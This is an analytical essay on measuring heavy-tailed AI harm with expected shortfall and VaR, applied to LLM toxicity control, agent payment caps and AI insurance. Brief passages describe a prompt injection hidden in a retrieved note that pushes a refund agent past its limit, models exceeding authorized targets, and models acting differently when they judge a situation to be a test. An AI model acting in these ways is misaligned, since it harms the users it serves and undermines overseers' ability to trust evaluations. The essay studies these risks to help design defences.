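An evaluator who can't show that losses have a finite mean can still report value at risk (VaR), which always exists because it is a percentile of the losses. Expected shortfall (ES) is infinite when the mean is infinite. Even when ES is finite, estimating it usually takes much more data than estimating VaR at the same level.

### Finite exactly when the mean is

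The mean is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to 1, and ES at level q is the average over the levels from q to 1. For losses that are never negative and any q below 1, two inequalities follow:

ES_q ≥ E[X], because the worst cases are at least as bad as the average case;

(1 − q) × ES_q ≤ E[X], because the worst cases contribute only part of the mean.

Together, the two lines imply that ES is finite if and only if the mean is finite. *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* (2026) therefore requires a finite mean in its definition of ES.

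The inequalities also imply that the 99% ES is between 1 and 100 times expected harm. It is exactly 100 times expected harm whenever no more than 1% of uses cause a loss, because the worst 1% then contains every loss. If a model causes losses in 1 use out of 10,000, for example, its 99% ES per use adds no information beyond expected harm.

For a Pareto distribution, the losses above VaR are again Pareto, with VaR as their minimum. Their mean is therefore

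ES_q = VaR_q × α/(α − 1), for α > 1.

The table gives both measures at the 99% level, in multiples of the smallest loss θ.

| α | 99% VaR | 99% ES | ES/VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6θ | 7.0θ | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 22θ | 65θ | 3 |
| 1.1 | 66θ | 724θ | 11 |
| 0.9 | 167θ | infinite | infinite |

As α falls from 1.1 to 0.9, VaR rises about two and a half times, but the VaR figures alone don't show where ES becomes infinite. In *Extreme value inference for heterogeneous heavy-tailed data*, Daouia, Hachem and Stupfler (2026) show that ES/VaR approaches the same α/(α − 1) as the level approaches 100% for any loss whose tail falls like a power law with α above 1, not only for exact Pareto losses.

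### The plain estimate and its error

The obvious estimate of ES is the average of the worst n(1 − q) losses in the sample. It converges to the true ES if the mean is finite and the distribution is continuous and strictly increasing at VaR, as Zwingmann and Holzmann (2016), in *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall*, prove. If the tail also has a finite variance, the error is approximately normal in large samples, with variance

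[Var(X | X > VaR) + q × (ES − VaR)²] / (n(1 − q)).

The denominator is the expected number of losses in the tail. The first term in the brackets is the spread of those losses. The second arises because the share of the sample that lands above the true VaR varies by chance. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a shortcut for computing the whole expression from data, which is to raise every loss below the estimated VaR to that VaR, take the ordinary sample variance, and divide by n(1 − q)².

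If losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 3 and a minimum of 1, the 99% VaR is 100^(1/3) ≈ 4.64 and ES is 1.5 times that, about 6.96. The losses above VaR have a variance of 0.75 × 4.64² ≈ 16.2, and the second term, which uses the difference between ES and VaR, is 0.99 × 2.32² ≈ 5.3. A sample of 10,000 losses has about 100 above VaR. Dividing the sum of the two terms by 100 gives 0.215, so the standard error of the ES estimate is about 0.46, or 7% of ES. A formula in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (Shevchenko, 2010) gives a standard error of about 0.15 for the VaR estimate, or 3% of VaR.

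### Too few losses in the tail

Raising the level to 99.9% leaves only ten losses to average. VaR is 10, ES is 15, and the standard error is about 3.2, or 21% of ES. Even that understates the uncertainty, because the average of ten heavy-tailed losses isn't close to normal. In 1 sample out of 20, the largest of the 10,000 losses exceeds 58, and that loss alone adds more than 5.8 to the estimate.

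When α is 2 or less, the tail variance is infinite and the formula gives no error bar. Like the sample average, the estimate converges if α is above 1, but it converges slowly and is usually too low. Estimating ES at level q from n losses is about as hard as estimating a mean from n(1 − q) losses. Taleb's formula for the hidden part of a mean, the part due to losses larger than any in the sample, therefore applies with n replaced by the number of tail losses.

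| α | Hidden share of ES, 100 tail losses | Hidden share of ES, 10 tail losses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 19% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 41% |
| 1.1 | 63% | 77% |

A finite variance doesn't make the estimate dependable either. In *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of the Expected Shortfall Risk*, Bartl and Eckstein (2026) ran a million simulations, each estimating the mean of the worst 10% from 3,250 Pareto losses with α = 2.2. The true value is about 5.2 if the smallest loss is 1. In 13,637 of the runs, the plain estimate missed by more than 1, and the highest estimate was 98.98. If the errors were normal, the chance of a miss of a given size would fall exponentially as the sample grows. Bartl and Eckstein prove that for Pareto losses it falls no faster than n^(−(α − 1)), which is barely faster than 1/n when α is just above 2.

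They also point out that the normal approximation can fail if VaR jumps at the chosen level, whether or not losses are heavy-tailed. AI losses may well have such jumps, since most uses cost nothing and many failures have a standard repair cost. In the database example, VaR jumps from $0 to $10 at a level just below 99%, so an evaluator would do better to choose 95% or 99.5%.

### Robust estimators

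To prevent wild estimates like 98.98, Bartl and Eckstein split the sample into equal blocks and estimate ES in each. They then choose two percentiles of the block estimates, somewhere between the 35th and the 65th, as limits. If the estimate from the whole sample lies between the limits, they keep it. Otherwise they move it to the nearer limit. In the same million simulations, this method with blocks of 250 produced 1,568 estimates that were off by more than 1, and its highest estimate was 7.83.

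The method needs a finite tail variance, and VaR must not change too steeply around the chosen level. With the constants that Bartl and Eckstein give, a proven 95% guarantee for the worst 1% of cases requires about 7.5 million losses. They believe much better constants are possible, and the simulations suggest the same.

For AI losses, the method has the same drawback as median-of-means. In a million uses of the coding assistant that include one lost database, the plain 99% ES is about $110, which is correct. Nearly every block lacks the lost database and has an ES of about $10, so the robust method also gives about $10. Bartl and Eckstein say the method also resists maliciously altered data, which is useful mainly when an extreme loss might be a recording error.

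*Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness* (2025) extends the idea to estimate a separate ES for each kind of case, which an evaluator might want for different types of query. Its method limits the influence of extreme observations but relaxes the limit as the sample grows, so the resulting bias shrinks. On heavy-tailed data, the method converges faster than ordinary least squares.

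### Extrapolating along a fitted tail

The other remedy is to assume that the tail is Pareto beyond some threshold and calculate the part the sample doesn't reach. The evaluator estimates α from the k largest losses, with the next largest as the threshold u. With d = k/(n(1 − q)), the number of times rarer the target level is than the threshold,

VaR_q ≈ u × d^(1/α), and ES_q ≈ VaR_q × α/(α − 1).

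Suppose that n = 10,000, k = 500, α = 1.5 and the smallest loss is 1. The threshold is then about 7.4. For the 99.9% level, d = 50, which gives a VaR of 100 and an ES of 300. If the evaluator estimated α as 1.4, an ordinary sampling error with 500 losses, the estimated ES would be about 420.

For independent losses with an exact Pareto tail, the formulas in *Time-Varying Tails* (2026) and those of Daouia and colleagues give the same relative standard error for ES:

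(1/(α√k)) × √(1 + (ln d + α/(α − 1))²).

Without the term α/(α − 1), the formula gives the error for VaR. The term accounts for the extra error in estimating ES, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1. The table applies the formulas to the same setting, with 10,000 losses, the 500 largest used in the fit, and a level of 99.9%.

| α | VaR, extrapolated | ES, extrapolated | ES, average of the worst ten |
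|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 8% | 21% |
| 1.5 | 12% | 21% | infinite variance |
| 1.1 | 16% | 61% | infinite variance |

Extrapolation helps if the tail is Pareto beyond the threshold. These percentages don't include the error from assuming the wrong tail shape. In simulations by Daouia and colleagues that mixed losses from different sources, ES was much harder to estimate than VaR. The estimates were visibly biased, and the calculated error bars were often wrong.

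*Improved Estimator of the Conditional Tail Expectation* (Laidi, Rassoul and Ould Rouis, 2020) covers α between 1 and 2, where losses have a finite mean but infinite variance. An older method replaces the k largest losses with a fitted Pareto tail and averages the rest of the tail directly. The paper adds a correction for tails that are only approximately Pareto. In 1,000 simulated samples of 1,000 losses with α = 1.5, the older method's estimates of 90% ES averaged 11.8 and the corrected method's averaged 14.3, compared with a true value of 13.8.

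We can't tell from their tables how far a single estimate is likely to be from the truth, though. The reported root mean squared errors are almost identical to the biases, which would mean that the estimates hardly varied from sample to sample. But by their theorem, the standard error in this setting would be about 12 if the fit used the 100 largest losses.

All of these formulas require α to be above 1, but a small sample can easily give a lower estimate. In the earlier Hill estimator example, the five largest of the 100 recorded losses gave an α of 0.97 with a threshold of $100,000. The formula then gives a 95% ES of about minus $3.3 million. If the largest loss were $600,000 instead of $1.2 million, α would be 1.12 and the ES would be about $920,000, although the five losses would average only $294,000.

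Daouia and colleagues faced this problem with 9,001 American data breaches from 2005 to 2019. They estimated 1/α at 2.02, which makes α about 0.5, so they estimated extreme percentiles instead of ES. They put the breach size to expect once in 15 years at 34 billion records, with a 95% interval from 20 to 57 billion. The largest breach in the data had 3 billion. The estimate amounts to more than four records for every person on Earth, which shows that a VaR estimate can be hard to believe even when VaR is well defined.

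### Importance sampling for ES

An evaluator who can choose how to generate losses can also use importance sampling, which draws large losses more often than they would naturally occur and weights them to compensate. *Efficient Calculation of Risk Measures by Importance Sampling* (Hult and Svensson, 2009) applies this method to VaR and ES. The VaR estimate is the loss above which the weights add up to 1 − q times the number of draws, and the evaluator calculates ES from the weighted losses above it.

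The method can give an estimate with finite variance even when the losses have infinite variance. If the losses are Pareto with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1, and the evaluator instead draws from a Pareto distribution with α = 0.5 and the same minimum, a loss of x has a weight of 3/x. Every weighted loss then equals the mean, 3, so a single draw would be enough to estimate it.

This works because the example assumes a known loss distribution. Hult and Svensson require known probability ratios, and finite second moments in the tail for both the weights and the weighted losses. A language model provides probabilities for its outputs, but nobody has probabilities for the losses those outputs cause.

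*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a related search over prompts that needs no access to a model's internals. The search moves in stages toward prompts that draw more severe behavior and tracks how probable those prompts are under a stated prompt distribution. In ten open-weight models and two frontier models, the behavior found became more severe with each stage. One of the behaviors was producing far too much text, which is closer to a real loss than most because a developer can convert answer length into computing costs.

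### Why prefer ES to VaR

Despite these difficulties, VaR is not a better choice. It ignores the size of the losses beyond it, and the VaR of combined losses can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose a company runs two independent AI agents, each with a 0.8% chance per day of causing a $1 million loss. The 99% VaR of each is zero. The chance that at least one causes a loss is about 1.6%, so the 99% VaR of the pair is $1 million. A developer could therefore meet a VaR limit by dividing one risky deployment into several small ones and having each assessed separately.

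This can't happen with ES. Each agent has a 99% ES of $800,000, and the pair's ES is about $1.01 million, which is less than their sum. Laidi and colleagues list four properties that define a *coherent* risk measure. One is *subadditivity*, which means that the combined risk never exceeds the sum of the separate risks. The others are that larger losses never give a lower risk, that doubling every loss doubles the risk, and that adding a fixed cost raises the risk by that cost. VaR has these three but is not always subadditive.

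The most common objection to expected shortfall (ES) is estimation error. *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios* (2026) compares estimators that banks might use. On its measure of underestimation, the median for the ES estimators was 25.7% with normal losses and 45.8% with a generalized Pareto tail at α = 3, compared with 21.1% and 33.0% for VaR. Defenders of ES usually reply that VaR estimates are steadier because VaR leaves out the part that is hard to estimate. That is a good reason not to be reassured by a steady VaR estimate, but it doesn't make an ES estimate from ten losses usable.

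Another objection is that ES forecasts are hard to check. We can compare two forecasts of a mean by their squared errors, because the true mean has the lowest squared error on average. A similar score exists for VaR but, as Zwingmann and Holzmann note, not for ES alone. However, Fissler and Ziegel showed in 2016 that one exists for VaR and ES together, so a regulator can ask developers to forecast both and score the pair.

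This answers the theoretical objection better than the practical one. Over 10,000 uses, about 100 losses should exceed a correct 99% VaR, and counting them is a simple check that works for any tail. Checking the ES requires comparing the average size of those losses with the forecast. If α is 1.5, that average has infinite variance, so checking an ES forecast takes roughly as much data as estimating ES.

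### ES for language models

Researchers have applied these measures to language models for several years, mostly with harm scores. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023), an early example by Nitsure and colleagues, compares models by stochastic dominance, a way of ranking whole distributions instead of averages. In the version most relevant here, one model ranks above another if its ES is no higher at any level. *SHARP* (2026) uses the mean "log-risk" of the worst 5% of prompts as its main safety measure for comparing models. An average of logarithms doesn't determine the average of the risks, so two models could tie on this measure but differ in the ES of their losses.

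Chen and colleagues went from measuring ES to controlling it in their 2025 paper by filtering the model's answers. For each test prompt, they sample a set of candidate answers, and a machine scorer rejects those above a toxicity cutoff. The loss for the prompt is the worst human rating among the remaining answers, or zero if none remain and the model declines to respond. They set the cutoff as high as they can while keeping the 95% upper confidence limit on ES below a target.

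A test of this method used a Llama 2 model's answers to 10,000 prompts, with 60% of the prompts used to set the cutoff and the rest to check it. The "human" ratings came from the classifier Detoxify, and the machine scorer was a deliberately biased version of it. The realized expected shortfall stayed at or below the target for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of cases. The guarantee holds only in the limit of a large sample and for prompts from the same distribution as those used to set the cutoff.

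The proof assumes a known maximum, which is reasonable for ratings but leaves out the main difficulty with losses. One alternative that Chen and colleagues tried is valid at every sample size, but with 6,000 prompts it must treat the worst 1.8% of cases as if they had the maximum rating. When the maximum is 1, this adds about 0.18 to the limit on ES for the worst 10%. If the maximum were a loss of $1 million, it would add about $175,000, however harmless the sampled answers were.

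In a follow-up, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, drop the assumption that the prompt distribution stays fixed. Their method adjusts the cutoff after every answer and relies on a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

ES_q = the minimum over c of c + E[(X − c)₊]/(1 − q),

where (X − c)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds c, or zero if it doesn't. For the ten losses used earlier to define ES, c = 4 gives 4 + 8.4/0.2 = 46, the ES at the 80% level, while c = 0 and c = 20 both give 50. The formula turns a tail measure into an ordinary average, which is much easier to control step by step.

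In tests on Llama 3.2-3B, the target ES was 0.1 for the worst 15% of toxicity scores. The realized ES stayed close to that target even when the experimenters made toxic answers steadily more common or changed their frequency in sudden jumps. A fixed cutoff that the 2025 method set from the first 1,000 samples was much too strict.

The proven guarantee is weaker than these results. After T answers, the realized ES can exceed the target by a margin proportional to 1/√T. For the worst 15%, the constants in the proof make this margin at least 14/√T, so getting it below 0.1 takes more than 18,000 answers. For the worst 1%, it takes about 650 million answers. The controller also adjusts only in response to harm that has already happened. This may be acceptable for rude answers, which are frequent and individually minor, but it is poorly suited to severe harms, such as an agent deleting databases.

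Toxicity scores between 0 and 1 always have a finite ES, so neither experiment bears on whether the ES of real losses is finite.

### Setting an acceptance threshold

A rule such as "expected shortfall (ES) must be below $5 million" is incomplete without a level, a unit of loss and a period over which losses are added up. The unit should measure actual loss rather than a harm score. The level and the period depend on each other. If only a few uses in 100,000 cause a loss, the 99% ES per use is just expected harm per use times 100, whereas the 99% ES per day is the average loss over the worst 1% of days.

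Shevchenko describes how to calculate ES for the total loss over a period. The simplest way is to simulate it: draw the number of failures, draw a severity for each, add them up, and repeat the process many times. ES is then the average of the worst simulated totals. (The method assumes that severities are independent of each other and of the number of failures.)

At a million uses a day, the coding assistant causes about $100,000 of small breakages and loses one database a day on average. If the database losses are independent, the daily 99% VaR is about $4.1 million and the 99% ES about $4.5 million. If they instead come in bursts of 1,000, about once every 1,000 days, expected harm is the same, but the 99% VaR drops to about $100,000 and the 99% ES rises to about $100 million. An evaluator using a VaR limit would favor the second deployment, while one using an ES limit would reject it,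 but only if the simulation had allowed for shared failures.

A longer period or a larger deployment makes greater demands on the tail. For heavy-tailed severities and a high level, Shevchenko gives the approximation

VaR_q of the total ≈ VaR of a single loss at level 1 − (1 − q)/E[N],

where E[N] is the expected number of harmful failures in the period. With 100 such failures a day, the 99% VaR per day depends on the worst 1 in 10,000 failures. For Pareto severities, this VaR grows in proportion to E[N]^(1/α), so at α = 0.7 ten times as many failures make it about 27 times as large. When α is above 1 and failures are numerous, the approximation tends to be too low, because the ordinary losses add up as well.

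Once the quantity is fixed, the evaluator should compare the threshold with the upper confidence limit, not with the estimate. In the worked example with α = 3, the estimated ES is 6.96 but the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 7.7, so a model with these results would fail a threshold of 7.5. Chen and colleagues use the same rule to set their cutoff.

If there is a cap M on the loss per use, the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev gives an upper limit that needs no tail model. Any fixed c makes the right-hand side at least as large as ES. So the evaluator can choose c before seeing the data, find an upper limit U on the mean of (X − c)₊ with a method for capped losses, such as Gaffke's, and report

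ES_q ≤ c + U/(1 − q).

After n independent uses without a loss, and with c = 0, this limit is about 3M/(n(1 − q)). With 10,000 loss-free uses and a cap M of $500, the 99% ES per use is at most about $15. With a cap of $1 million, the limit is about $30,000. If n(1 − q) is less than 3, the result is larger than M, so the test doesn't improve on the cap. For the 99.9% ES, improving on the cap therefore takes more than 3,000 loss-free uses.

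Without a cap or a tail model that the evaluator can defend, no finite upper limit on ES is valid. The evaluator can still set an upper limit on an exceedance probability, such as the chance that one use causes a loss above $1 million. This requires only a count of such losses, and the probability is defined even if the mean loss is infinite. However, the limit doesn't reflect how far above $1 million a loss might go, and setting it can take a very large sample. In a deployment with a million uses a day, showing with 95% confidence that such losses occur less than once a year on average would take about 1.1 billion uses with no such loss.

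Stress scenarios don't require probabilities. The evaluator describes a specific accident, such as an agent deleting every database that its credentials can reach, and works out how large the loss would be given the systems involved. The acceptance rule is that no listed scenario may cause a loss above a stated limit. This rule can't cover accidents that nobody thought to list. But if a scenario's loss is too large, the developer can narrow the agent's permissions until the loss is acceptable. If the new restriction limits every kind of loss from a use, it also provides the cap M needed for the ES calculation.

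## From estimates to a deployment decision

In this invented example, a company wants to release an AI agent that issues refunds and pays invoices without a person checking each payment. It tests the agent in 20,000 sessions, and 12 of them cause harm. The evaluator has much better data than usual because the sessions are independent and representative of real use, and the company knows what each harmful failure would have cost. Severity follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1,000, but the evaluator doesn't know the tail index α.

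### Expected harm with and without a limit

The estimated probability of a harmful failure is 12/20,000, or 0.06%. At α = 1.3 the mean severity is $1,000 × 1.3/0.3 ≈ $4,333, so expected harm is $2.60 per session. At α = 1.05 it is $12.60, and at α = 0.9 it is infinite.

Now suppose the payment system lets the agent move at most $10 million in one session. If we count every larger loss as $10 million, the three figures become $2.47, $5.03 and $9.67. Counting losses this way is a little pessimistic, because a system that refuses an oversized payment outright may prevent the whole loss. The largest figure is now only about four times the smallest, whereas without the cap the evaluator couldn't tell whether expected harm was a few dollars or infinite.

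The 12 losses can't narrow down α much. If the best estimate from them were α = 1.05, the 95% interval would run from 0.54 to 1.72, which includes all three candidates. If the true α is 1.05, excluding an infinite mean would take about 1,700 harmful failures, or 2.8 million sessions, and that calculation depends entirely on the Pareto assumption.

The failure rate is uncertain too. Its exact 95% interval runs from 0.031% to 0.105%, and using the ends of that interval would multiply each estimate by 0.52 or 1.75.

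| α | Expected harm, no limit | Expected harm, $10 million limit | Range from the failure rate alone, with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | $2.60 | $2.47 | $1.28 to $4.32 |
| 1.05 | $12.60 | $5.03 | $2.60 to $8.78 |
| 0.9 | infinite | $9.67 | $5.00 to $16.89 |

With the limit in place, the two sources of uncertainty are about equally large. More testing would steadily reduce the source shown in the last column.

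Because 0.06% of sessions cause harm, expected shortfall (ES) per session provides information beyond expected harm only at levels above 99.94%. At 99.99%, ES is the average loss over the worst sixth of the harmful failures. With the $10 million limit, this is about $16,000 at α = 1.3, $40,000 at α = 1.05 and $85,000 at α = 0.9. Without the limit, it would be $116,000 at α = 1.05 and infinite at α = 0.9.

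### How far a lower limit helps

Suppose the agent saves the company $6 of staff time per session. With a $10 million limit, the release is worthwhile if α = 1.05 and a mistake if α = 0.9, and the evaluator can't tell which value is right. The company could run millions more sessions to find out, or it could lower the limit in an afternoon.

| Limit per session | α = 1.3 | α = 1.05 | α = 0.9 | 95% upper limit with no severity model |
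|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.60 | $12.60 | infinite | infinite |
| $10 million | $2.47 | $5.03 | $9.67 | $9,720 |
| $100,000 | $2.10 | $3.07 | $4.11 | $97 |
| $10,000 | $1.60 | $1.91 | $2.15 | $9.72 |

At a limit of $10,000, the deployment decision hardly depends on which α is right. Even with the highest failure rate in the interval, expected harm at α = 0.9 is $3.76, well below the $6 saving.

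The last column drops the Pareto assumption. It uses the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate, 0.097%, and assumes every harmful failure costs the maximum. With the $10 million cap, this gives an upper limit of $9,720, which is too high to be useful. Gaffke's method would lower it to about $1,500 if the 12 losses were all small. A cap therefore makes the upper limit finite, but the cap must be low for that limit to be useful. Relying on the $9.67 in the table still means guessing the shape of the tail between the largest observed loss and $10 million.

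A lower limit also adds approval costs. Suppose 1 session in 100 involves a legitimate payment above $10,000, which now needs a person's approval at $20 a time. That adds $0.20 per session. Lowering the limit from $10 million to $10,000 saves between $0.87 and $7.52 per session, so the savings exceed the approval cost at all three values of α, provided the approvers catch the bad payments.

### What makes a limit count as a cap

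The calculation needs a limit that holds every time. An instruction in the prompt not to pay more than $10,000 isn't enough, because the model may fail to follow it for the same reason it makes the bad payment.

Srivastava illustrates the difference with an invented refund agent. In 3 of 20 tests, an instruction hidden in a retrieved note gets the agent to attempt a refund above its threshold. The developer then adds a check on the server, outside the model. An independent reviewer forces the agent to attempt an oversized refund 60 times, and the check blocks every one. The 95% interval for the check's failure rate is 0 to 6.0%.

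Those 60 attempts alone don't justify stating a cap. If the payments agent's $10,000 check failed 6% of the time and the loss then had no limit, expected harm at α = 1.05 would rise from $1.91 to $2.55, which is tolerable, but at α = 0.9 it would again be infinite. Any failure rate above zero would make it infinite at α = 0.9, and no number of forced attempts can show that the rate is zero.

The evidence for a cap therefore has to come mostly from the design. Srivastava asks reviewers to confirm that a control operates outside the model's judgment, that the model cannot get around it, and that it blocks payments when it breaks. Forced attempts then test that argument for mistakes. This is much more like how engineers certify a pressure valve than how laboratories evaluate a language model. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025)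 compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found the same mixture in all five, with deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events and probability estimates for the rest.

A per-session limit also does little to cap the daily total. With 20,000 sessions a day and a limit of $10,000 each, one attack that works on every session could cost $200 million. The company needs a second limit on the total that all copies of the agent can pay in a day, and Srivastava's refund agent has both limits.

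Permissions can be narrowed without setting a monetary limit. The popular "rule of two" breaks the chain of events that an attack needs by allowing an agent at most two of three powers: reading untrusted input, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. Under this rule, an agent that reads strangers' emails and can see customer records cannot send the records out.

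### Harms that no permission limits

Some harms begin only after the model has produced its output. If it explains how to culture a pathogen, the number of people who die depends on what the reader does next. The harm from a security flaw in code that thousands of firms copy, or from advice that leads someone to self-harm, also depends on what people do afterward. A developer can lower the probability of such outputs, but nothing in its systems limits the severity of the harm once the model has produced one.

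Leaks of private data fall in between. The refund agent can also read customer accounts, and Srivastava classifies disclosure to the wrong person as irreversible. A server can restrict each query to one customer's records, which limits how many people a leak affects but not how badly it harms each of them, for example if a stalker gets their address.

Many users can also suffer losses at once. Even if each customer has a sensible limit, a defect in the underlying model can push all of them to their limits on the same day. The sum of those limits caps the total loss, but for a popular model that sum could be larger than the damage anyone is trying to rule out.

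### How insurers use red-team results

Insurers need an expected loss before they can set a premium, so they have more reason than most to turn test results into money. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a paper whose contributors include insurers and AI researchers, propose this formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin).

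Exposure is the amount of use, and the accumulation loading is an extra charge for the chance that one cause produces many claims at once. The probability comes from "performance evaluations", which test the system under deployment conditions, while red-teaming helps estimate severity. Separating the two is sensible because it keeps adversarial samples out of the frequency estimate.

However, they claim too much for red-teaming. They write that it "bounds the upper end of the severity distribution" by finding the most damaging things a system will do under attack. The worst loss a red team finds shows that a loss of that size is possible, so it is a *lower* bound on the worst possible loss. An upper bound would require knowing that the red team could not have missed anything worse.

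For the payments agent with α = 1.05, the largest of 12 randomly sampled losses is typically about $15,500. An insurer who mistook that for the maximum possible loss would estimate expected harm at $2.14 per session, compared with $5.03 under the $10 million limit and $12.60 with no limit. A good red team should do better than random sampling because it looks for expensive failures, but attackers keep looking after the red team's budget runs out.

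Trout and colleagues say that a system which resists sustained pressure to make unauthorized transactions has a "meaningfully truncated" tail. They are right if it resists because a server refuses such transactions, since the red team has then tested the control that truncates the tail. But if it resists because the model has learned to refuse, the red team has shown only that the attacks it tried didn't work. Trout and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they discuss discounts. They want underwriters to charge less when a system's defenses against hidden instructions give guarantees by design than when they are filters that a creative attacker can get past. Comparable discounts reach about 40% in nuclear insurance and 25% in cyber insurance.

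The other source for estimating severity is past claims. Because few costs are publicly recorded, Trout and colleagues expect insurers to rely on their own records and on similar accidents that didn't involve AI.

An insurer can also tolerate more uncertainty about the tail than a regulator can, because the policy caps what the insurer pays. Suppose a policy on the payments agent covers losses above the first $10,000, up to $1 million per session. Even with no limit on the agent itself, the expected payout per session is $0.75 at α = 1.3, $2.20 at α = 1.05 and $4.43 at α = 0.9. An insurer that charged $6 per session could expect a profit at any of these values. The company or its customers bear any harm above the policy limit, so the premium is evidence only about the insured part of the loss.

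Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, build such contract terms into their pricing. They estimate the insured loss for each episode from the customer, the task and the agent's recorded actions, then set the premium at

(1 + θ) × expected payout + λ × ES of the payout at the 95% level,

where θ and λ are the insurer's loadings (this θ has nothing to do with the smallest Pareto loss). For the payments agent, the second term is just 20λ times the expected payout, unless the insurer calculates ES for a whole portfolio over a month or a year.

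In a simulated portfolio, pricing each episode separately, instead of charging every customer of the same model the same price, cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. Under the uniform price, low-exposure customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while some financial customers were implicitly subsidized by up to $55,000. The dollar amounts come from the researchers' own rules and scenarios, so they don't measure what AI accidents cost. But the simulation illustrates why a model's red-team score can't determine a premium, because a deletion that is trivial on a test server can be ruinous at a bank.

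Xu and colleagues also applied controls such as review and sandboxing to 1,000 recorded runs of a coding agent, which lowered the 95% ES of the estimated losses by 72%. Their theorem on the number of episodes needed for accurate pricing assumes that no loss exceeds a known bound B and that the agent has a defined role with limited permissions. If nothing else changes, the required number grows with B⁴, so doubling B multiplies it by 16. They conclude that an unrestricted general-purpose agent isn't insurable as such.

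Pooling doesn't help with shared failures. Say there is a 1% chance that a bad model update makes the mean loss $1,000 per session instead of $5. However many sessions the insurer covers, the standard deviation of the average loss stays near

√(0.01 × 0.99) × ($1,000 − $5) ≈ $99.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions for insurability, including a bounded maximum loss and independence between losses. It compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements, and identifies dependence on a few foundation models as the one new obstacle. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of the enterprise market. For now, they advise insurers to exclude losses that start with the model provider. For weapons, collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control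 over AI, they look to mutual pools, catastrophe bonds and government backstops. The private market therefore prices the part of the distribution that tests can inform and leaves most of the far tail to these other arrangements.

### What developers publish

To do the payments calculation for a frontier model, an outsider would need the number of failures, the number of trials, the source of the prompts and the loss from a failure. The first two should be easy to publish, but Kaur looked at nine developer documents and found only one measure with both. The announcements of late 2026 still tend to give percentages.

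For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement compares how often two models went beyond their authorized target when faced with a difficult or impossible task. The older model, tested without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and the new one 0%. This is plainly an improvement, but how high the new model's true rate could still be depends on the number of trials. At 95% confidence, it could be as high as 5.8% with 50 independent trials, or 0.3% with 1,000. Neither figure would measure the harm from going beyond the target, which could mean reading an extra file or breaking into another company's server.

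Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caveat to its alignment section that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Readers should weigh that absence together with the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

OpenAI drew its challenging requests from production traffic and from human red-teamers, so the resulting rates don't apply to ordinary use. In the same system card, OpenAI also forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment on its internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. This begins to fill a gap in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, although OpenAI's staff may not use the agent as customers do.

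OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) organizes much of its risk assessment around whether the models reach "High" or "Critical" capability in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. Touzet and colleagues object to treating such results as measures of risk. They see a capability score as an input to a risk model, which must also cover who would misuse the capability, against what target, and by what steps harm would follow. Capability thresholds do seem to have the advantage that developers can test for them before release. That is a reason to use them as triggers for safeguards, but it doesn't make them estimates of harm.

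Anthropic comes closer to the language of expected loss. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". It also claims that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to exist undetected, and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader can't multiply these phrases together or compare the result with a threshold.

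The word "low" needs a justification, just as a number does. Readers can check a range with stated assumptions more easily than an adjective, though a precise number that nobody can justify is no improvement.

Evaluation awareness makes the published rates harder to use. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the model's automated audit transcripts, a judge found that it internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. Without one, an outsider can't correct a measured failure rate for evaluation awareness.

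### What rules ask for

Touzet and colleagues say the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explicitly calls on its signatories to model systemic risks. They would go further and have regulators require developers to provide such models. Independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with tolerance levels set in advance. They leave the choice of those levels to policymakers.

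American bank supervisors have long expected banks to validate and monitor their models. They revised their guidance on this in April 2026, but Srivastava points out that a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI. The guidance therefore gives a bank using the payments agent no standard for estimating the agent's risk, although it gives one for a much simpler credit-scoring model.

### Four criteria for the decision

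*Expected harm* is the most suitable criterion when many independent uses each risk a modest loss. With the $10,000 limit and α = 1.05, the payments company would lose about $14 million over 7.3 million sessions a year and save about $44 million. No other criterion allows this comparison of costs with benefits. Expected harm also gives equal weight to a dollar lost in a common failure and a dollar lost in a rare one, so developers have no reason to fix only the dramatic cases. Its weakness is that the company receives the savings while customers may bear the losses, and a low average loss doesn't compensate a customer who loses everything.

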